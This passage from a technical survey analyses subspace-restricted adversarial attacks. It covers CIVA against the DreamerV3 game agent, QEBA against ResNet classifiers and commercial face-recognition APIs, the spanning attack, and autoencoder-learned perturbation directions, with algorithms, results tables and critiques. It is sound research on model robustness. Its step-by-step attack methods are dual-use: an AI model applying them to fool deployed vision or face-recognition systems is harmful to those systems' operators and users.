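By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to αⱼ is vⱼ·g, where g is the input gradient at x + r. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget ε sets all the coefficients to zero and repeats four steps:

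1. Compute g at the current point x + r.
2. Compute the k inner products v₁·g, …, v_k·g.
3. Move the coefficients a fixed distance in the direction of these k numbers.
4. If the vector of coefficients is longer than ε, shorten it to ε.

The directions are perpendicular unit vectors, so r has the same length as its vector of coefficients, and step 4 enforces the budget. If the boundary is flat, every step points along the boundary's normal projected onto the subspace, which is the best direction in the subspace.

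A limit on each pixel is harder to enforce, because no simple formula gives the nearest permitted set of coefficients. *CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) clips every pixel to the limit and then projects the result back onto the subspace. The projection can push some pixels over the limit again, so *CIVA* clips once more before using the perturbation. This final clip can move the perturbation slightly out of the subspace.

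Step 1 takes as much computation as it does in an unrestricted attack, so the subspace saves no gradient computations per step. An unrestricted attacker with enough steps also does at least as well on the same objective. The restriction can still help if the attacker has time for only a few steps, or if the objective is a stand-in for the attacker's actual goal. Both conditions hold in the experiments of Wang, Zhu and colleagues.

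### Attacking an agent that acts on video

The attack targets DreamerV3, an agent that learns to play games and control simulated bodies from images. The agent carries an internal state from frame to frame, and part of its network, the critic, estimates its future reward. The attacker wants the agent to collect less reward and may change each pixel of each frame by up to 24/255. Since the attacker cannot differentiate through the game, the attack lowers the critic's estimate instead.

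Wang, Zhu and colleagues ran the agent undisturbed and computed a perturbation for each of 600 frames, using eight gradient steps against the critic. They stacked these perturbations into a 600 × 12,288 matrix and kept the top 32 right singular vectors. During the attack, they searched the span of these vectors with eight steps per frame, starting from the previous frame's coefficients. They averaged the old coefficients (weight 0.75) with the new ones (weight 0.25) so that the perturbation changed smoothly over time.

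The 32 directions account for over 95% of the squared length of the 600 perturbations. For 600 random vectors in the same space, the figure would be below 8%. The 95% result is by far the strongest concentration any of these papers reports, but the 600 frames come from one task and look much alike. Wang, Zhu and colleagues also measured the concentration on the same perturbations they used to compute the directions, not on new frames.

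They attribute the concentration to the size of the agent's internal state, which they put at about 32 dimensions. By the chain rule, the critic's gradient at one frame lies in a space with no more dimensions than the internal state, but that space can change from frame to frame, so the argument holds only if neighbouring frames also have similar gradients. The figure of 32 is also doubtful, because in the standard design it is the number of categorical variables in the state, each of which has many possible values.

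The table shows how much each attack reduced the reward on three tasks: making a simulated body walk, playing Pong, and surviving in the open-ended game Crafter.

| Attack | Walker | Pong | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change in action probabilities (MAD) | 2% | 67% | 20% |
| One fixed pattern for all frames (UAP-RL) | 23% | 14% | 30% |
| Attacker trained by reinforcement learning (PA-AD) | 17% | 19% | 20% |
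| Penalty for detectable changes (Illusory) | 17% | 24% | 20% |
| Largest distance between action distributions (DAPGD) | 19% | 10% | 10% |
| Subspace search (CIVA) | 26% | 86% | 30% |

The subspace search did best on two tasks and tied on the third. On the walker, it beat a single fixed pattern by only three points. On Pong, the score fell from 21 to 3, so the agent still outscored its opponent.

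The figures are based on five episodes per attack, and the paper gives no measure of spread. The six attacked scores for Pong may not be five-episode means, because all six are whole numbers, and the mean of five whole-number scores is whole only about one time in five.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues also varied the attack on the walker:

| Variant | Reward drop | Similarity to the original frames |
|---|---|---|
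| Full attack | 26.1% | 0.71 |
| Without averaging over time | 26.8% | 0.68 |
| Random subspace of 32 directions | 6.9% | 0.61 |
| All pixels, without averaging over time | 12.6% | 0.91 |
| Gradients of the reward predictor instead of the critic | 4.8% | 0.83 |

The comparison with the random subspace shows that the choice of directions matters a great deal. Both attacks search 32 directions with the same procedure, but the random one did only about a quarter as much damage, even though it altered the frames more visibly (a similarity of 1 means no change). A typical random subspace of this size has an alignment of only 0.05 with any given gradient.

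The result of the attack on all pixels is harder to interpret, because it lowered the reward by less than half as much as the subspace search without averaging, even though it could have used any perturbation in the subspace. It may have used less of its budget, since it left the frames much closer to the originals. The subspace attack may also do better because it keeps pushing in similar directions, so that the effects build up in the agent's internal state. The fixed pattern's good result on the walker fits this second explanation, but its poor result on Pong does not.

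The last variant replaces the critic with the reward predictor both when computing the directions and when searching them. The results show that the reward predictor is a poor objective, but not whether the singular vectors of its gradients are poor directions.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues say that the subspace search takes roughly a tenth as long as the attack on all pixels because it optimises 32 coefficients instead of 12,288 pixel values. But their algorithm still computes the gradient for all 12,288 pixel values at every step, so optimising fewer numbers cannot explain most of the speedup.

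They also argue that restricting the attack to the subspace sacrifices little strength, because the lost strength is quadratic in the part of the best perturbation that the subspace misses. This argument assumes that the critic's gradient is zero on pixels that have reached the limit. At a constrained optimum, the gradient has to be zero only on pixels below the limit. The lost strength can therefore be proportional to the missing part, which is a greater loss than a quadratic one when that part is small.

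### Estimating the gradient from queries

An attacker who sees only the model's outputs has a better reason to restrict the search. If the model returns a score f, the attacker can draw a random vector u from the subspace, with independent standard Gaussian coefficients, and subtract f(x) from f(x + σu) for a small number σ. The difference divided by σ is approximately u·∇f(x). After B such queries, the attacker multiplies each u by its measured value and averages the results to estimate the part of the gradient that lies in the subspace.

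A rough calculation, which comes from none of the papers, gives its accuracy. Scale the true gradient to length 1 and call it g, and let a be its alignment with the subspace. Each measured value is then u·g. On average, the estimate's inner product with g is a², and its squared length is

a²(B + k + 1)/B.

The k in this formula is noise. Each u points mostly in directions unrelated to g, and B random vectors only partly cancel one another there. Dividing the inner product by the typical length gives

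cosine ≈ a√(B/(B + k)).

With B = 100, k = 1,000 and an alignment of 0.3, the cosine is about 0.09. In the full space of 150,528 dimensions, the alignment is 1 but the cosine is only about 0.026.

The table shows the trade-off for a made-up series of alignments.

| Directions k | Assumed alignment | Cosine with 100 queries | Cosine with 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
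| 100 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 150,528 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

With 100 queries per estimate, 100 directions are best, but with 10,000 queries noise matters less and the attacker can use 10,000 directions. The squared cosine is about s_k B/(B + k), where s_k is the captured share, so adding a direction improves the estimate only if its eigenvalue is larger than s_k/(B + k).

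The cosine cannot exceed a, however many queries the attacker makes, because the estimate always stays in the subspace. If the attacker can make at least k queries, testing v₁, …, v_k one at a time is more efficient than testing random vectors, because it measures the projected gradient almost exactly and gives a cosine of about a.

If the model returns only a label, each query gives a sign instead of a number. When B is much smaller than k, using only signs lowers the cosine by about 20%, which agrees with Li and colleagues' theorem for perpendicular test vectors. The attacker must also work at the decision boundary, because small perturbations elsewhere all produce the same label.

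### QEBA

The attack that Li and colleagues call QEBA therefore works along the boundary. It has an original image and a wrong label that it wants the model to give it. It starts from a different image that already has the wrong label, and moves it towards the original until it reaches the boundary. Then it repeats three operations:

1. Estimate the gradient at the boundary from 100 random perturbations in the subspace.
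2. Step along the estimate, further into the region with the wrong label.
3. Move back towards the original image, using a binary search to stop at the boundary.

Each round should bring the image closer to the original. Only the steps in operation 2 lie in the subspace. The final perturbation also contains a reduced contribution from the starting image, so it is not strictly confined to the subspace.

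Li and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 on 50 pairs of ImageNet images, using four search spaces. One was the full input space, which an earlier attack called HopSkipJump also used. The other three had 9,408 dimensions each: patterns interpolated from a coarse grid, low-frequency waves, and the top principal components of gradients averaged over five other networks. The table shows the share of pairs for which the attack found a perturbation below a given ℓ2 length. The lengths are for pixel values between 0 and 1 and are converted from the paper's mean squared errors.

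| Length below | Queries | Full space | Interpolated | Low-frequency | Gradient components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.3 | 5,000 | 16% | 40% | 42% | 36% |
| 12.3 | 10,000 | 50% | 74% | 76% | 74% |
| 12.3 | 20,000 | 84% | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| 3.9 | 5,000 | 2% | 8% | 6% | 4% |
| 3.9 | 10,000 | 6% | 32% | 30% | 20% |
| 3.9 | 20,000 | 28% | 70% | 66% | 68% |

All three subspaces clearly beat the full space. The comparison used only 50 pairs, so each pair counts for two percentage points, and most gaps between the three subspaces are too small to be meaningful. Unlike the interpolated patterns, which required no gradients, the gradient components required 280,000 from each of five networks.

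The subspace saves fewer queries than an alignment of 0.5 would suggest. That alignment doubles the cosine, and an attacker in the full space would need four times as many queries per estimate for the same gain. But the gradient components reached 74% with 10,000 queries at the larger length, and the full-space attack reached 84% with 20,000, so the subspace saved less than half of the queries in this comparison. The binary searches also use queries, and the subspace does not reduce how many they need.

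Li and colleagues also used the three subspaces to attack two commercial face recognition services, Face++ and Microsoft Azure, with one pair of images for each. The resulting perturbations were smaller and smoother than those found in the full space. These services accept images with only 256 levels per colour, and rounding can erase or distort a small test perturbation. The attack therefore rounds each test image before sending it and bases the estimate on the perturbation that remains.

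### Directions from images instead of gradients

The spanning attack needs no substitute model (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, *Spanning attack*, 2020). It takes about 1,000 unlabelled images, treats each as a vector of pixel values, and searches the span of these vectors. Results for two simpler classifiers motivate this choice. A linear support vector machine's weight vector is a weighted sum of its training inputs, so the normal to its decision boundary lies in their span. Wang, Zhang and colleagues prove that the shortest adversarial perturbation for a nearest-neighbour classifier also lies in the span of its training inputs.

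Wang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether this holds for neural networks. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi proved that two-layer ReLU networks can have large gradients perpendicular to the subspace that contains the training data, which suggests that it does not hold for those networks.

The method still worked on ImageNet. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 that returns scores, with 1,000 test images, an ℓ2 budget of 12.3 and at most 10,000 queries per image. The mean includes only successful attacks.

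| Search space | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| Full input space | 97.1% | 590 |
| Span of 1,000 ImageNet images | 99.1% | 330 |
| Span of images from Flickr8k, another dataset | 99.0% | 318 |
| Random subspace | 96.0% | 654 |
| Top 800 singular vectors of the ImageNet images | 99.1% | 354 |
| Bottom 800 singular vectors of the ImageNet images | 99.1% | 299 |

The mean number of queries fell from 2,392 to 1,053 for Sign-OPT, an attack that uses only the model's output labels. About 400 images were enough for the score-based attack to beat the full-space search.

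The random subspace did slightly worse than the full space, as expected, because its low alignment cancels the gain from having fewer dimensions. The attack still succeeded on 96% of the images because the budget was so large. If the typical distance to the boundary is about 0.2 on this scale, as estimated earlier for CaffeNet, restricting the search to a random subspace of 1,000 directions raises it to about 2.5, far below the budget of 12.3. An attacker in this experiment therefore loses little by missing the part of the gradient outside the subspace.

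The last two rows show how much this decomposition differs from that of the gradient matrix. The top singular vectors of the images are the strongest patterns in the images, and the attack did better without these vectors. Wang, Zhang and colleagues explain that adversarial perturbations tend to point away from the directions in which natural images vary. The two sets share 600 of the 1,000 vectors, so the gap between 299 and 354 queries comes from swapping only 200 vectors.

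They also adapted an older attack by Yan, Guo and Zhang, which trains substitute models and searches the span of their gradients at the image under attack. With only 1,000 labelled training images, it succeeded on 59% of the images against the ResNet-50. The original attack used 75,000 labelled images and limited the change to each pixel, so this comparison puts it at a disadvantage. The result still shows that substitute gradients are of little use when the substitutes are bad classifiers.

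### A learned set of directions

*Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) uses an already trained substitute, the convolutional image network DenseNet-121. The attack computes the substitute's gradients at 9,000 images and trains an autoencoder on these gradients. The autoencoder's encoder compresses each gradient to a short code, and its decoder reconstructs the gradient from the code. The autoencoder must also reconstruct a second version of each gradient, which keeps mainly the parts of the image that matter for the substitute's decision.

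After training, the attacker feeds random codes to the decoder and uses the resulting patterns as test perturbations in an existing attack. The decoder is nonlinear, so its patterns do not form a subspace. The attack steps along an average of several decoded patterns, and the decoder may be unable to produce that average.

The table shows the median ℓ2 length of the perturbations for three attacks that use only labels, before and after this change. The paper used 100 images for each model and another 1,000 for the vision transformer.

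| Model under attack | HopSkipJump | Sign-OPT | RamBoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 1.63 → 1.07 | 5.57 → 1.71 | 1.88 → 1.10 |
| EfficientNet, ImageNet | 2.05 → 1.40 | 5.32 → 2.46 | 2.05 → 1.32 |
| ResNet-50, bird species | 2.64 → 0.82 | 3.05 → 0.55 | 2.53 → 1.04 |
| ResNet-34, car models | 2.94 → 2.51 | 3.09 → 2.23 | 2.73 → 1.79 |

The learned patterns helped in every case. On the bird classifier, HopSkipJump needed about 10,000 queries to reduce accuracy to 66% with perturbations of length at most 2, while the modified attack needed fewer than 1,000. The patterns also reduced the median perturbation length from 2.95 to 0.88 on a bird classifier with adversarial training.

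The substitute and the images do not have to match the target closely. Against the vision transformer, three convolutional substitutes gave medians between 1.24 and 1.43, compared with 1.63 for the unmodified attack. Against a bird classifier trained from scratch, the unmodified attack had a median of 1.81. Gradients computed at photographs of faces reduced the median to about 0.76. Gradients computed at ImageNet images reduced it to about 0.6 with 9,000 images and to 0.72 with only 1,000.

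The paper then replaces the autoencoder with principal components of the DenseNet-121 gradients at the same 9,000 images. This attack did about as well as the unmodified attack and clearly worse than the one with the autoencoder, though the paper shows the comparison only as curves. The paper concludes that the useful gradients form a curved set, which a linear method cannot capture.

### Why the results differ

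The experiment with principal components does not test the leading singular vectors, because the attack must have searched essentially the whole span of the sampled gradients, including every direction that occurred in only one of them. The paper reports keeping 9,024 components, but 9,000 gradients span at most 9,000 directions. By contrast, Li and colleagues kept 9,408 of a possible 150,528 directions, and Wang, Zhu and colleagues kept 32 of 600.

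By the rough formula, a subspace of 9,000 directions gives the same cosine as the full space if its alignment is about 0.24, the typical alignment of a random subspace of that size. If the estimate's accuracy determined the result, the DenseNet-121 gradients captured only about 6% of the squared length of the target's gradients. Li and colleagues' alignment of 0.5 corresponds to 25%. They had about 30 times as many images, and averaging over five networks would have cancelled some of each network's peculiarities. The paper on learned directions does not report an alignment, so the 6% figure is only an inference from the attack's performance.

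Differences between the substitute and the target must reduce the alignment somewhat. Wang, Zhu and colleagues avoid this loss because they compute their directions on the agent they attack. But a bad substitute cannot be the main reason the principal components failed, since the autoencoder learned from gradients of the same DenseNet-121 and worked well against the same kinds of target.

Nonlinearity is a possible reason, but the autoencoder also has the advantage of a convolutional decoder. The decoder builds every pattern by enlarging a small grid and applying the same filters at every position, so what it learns about gradients in one corner of an image applies everywhere. Principal component analysis treats the pixels as unrelated coordinates and has to learn each position separately, which takes many more images.

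Li and colleagues' interpolated patterns suggest that this spatial structure may matter more than nonlinearity. The patterns are linear and use no gradients, yet they did as well as the principal components of 280,000 gradients. An attacker could test this by running the 2026 attack once with interpolated patterns and once with only the first few hundred principal components, and measuring how well each subspace aligns with the target's gradients at new images.
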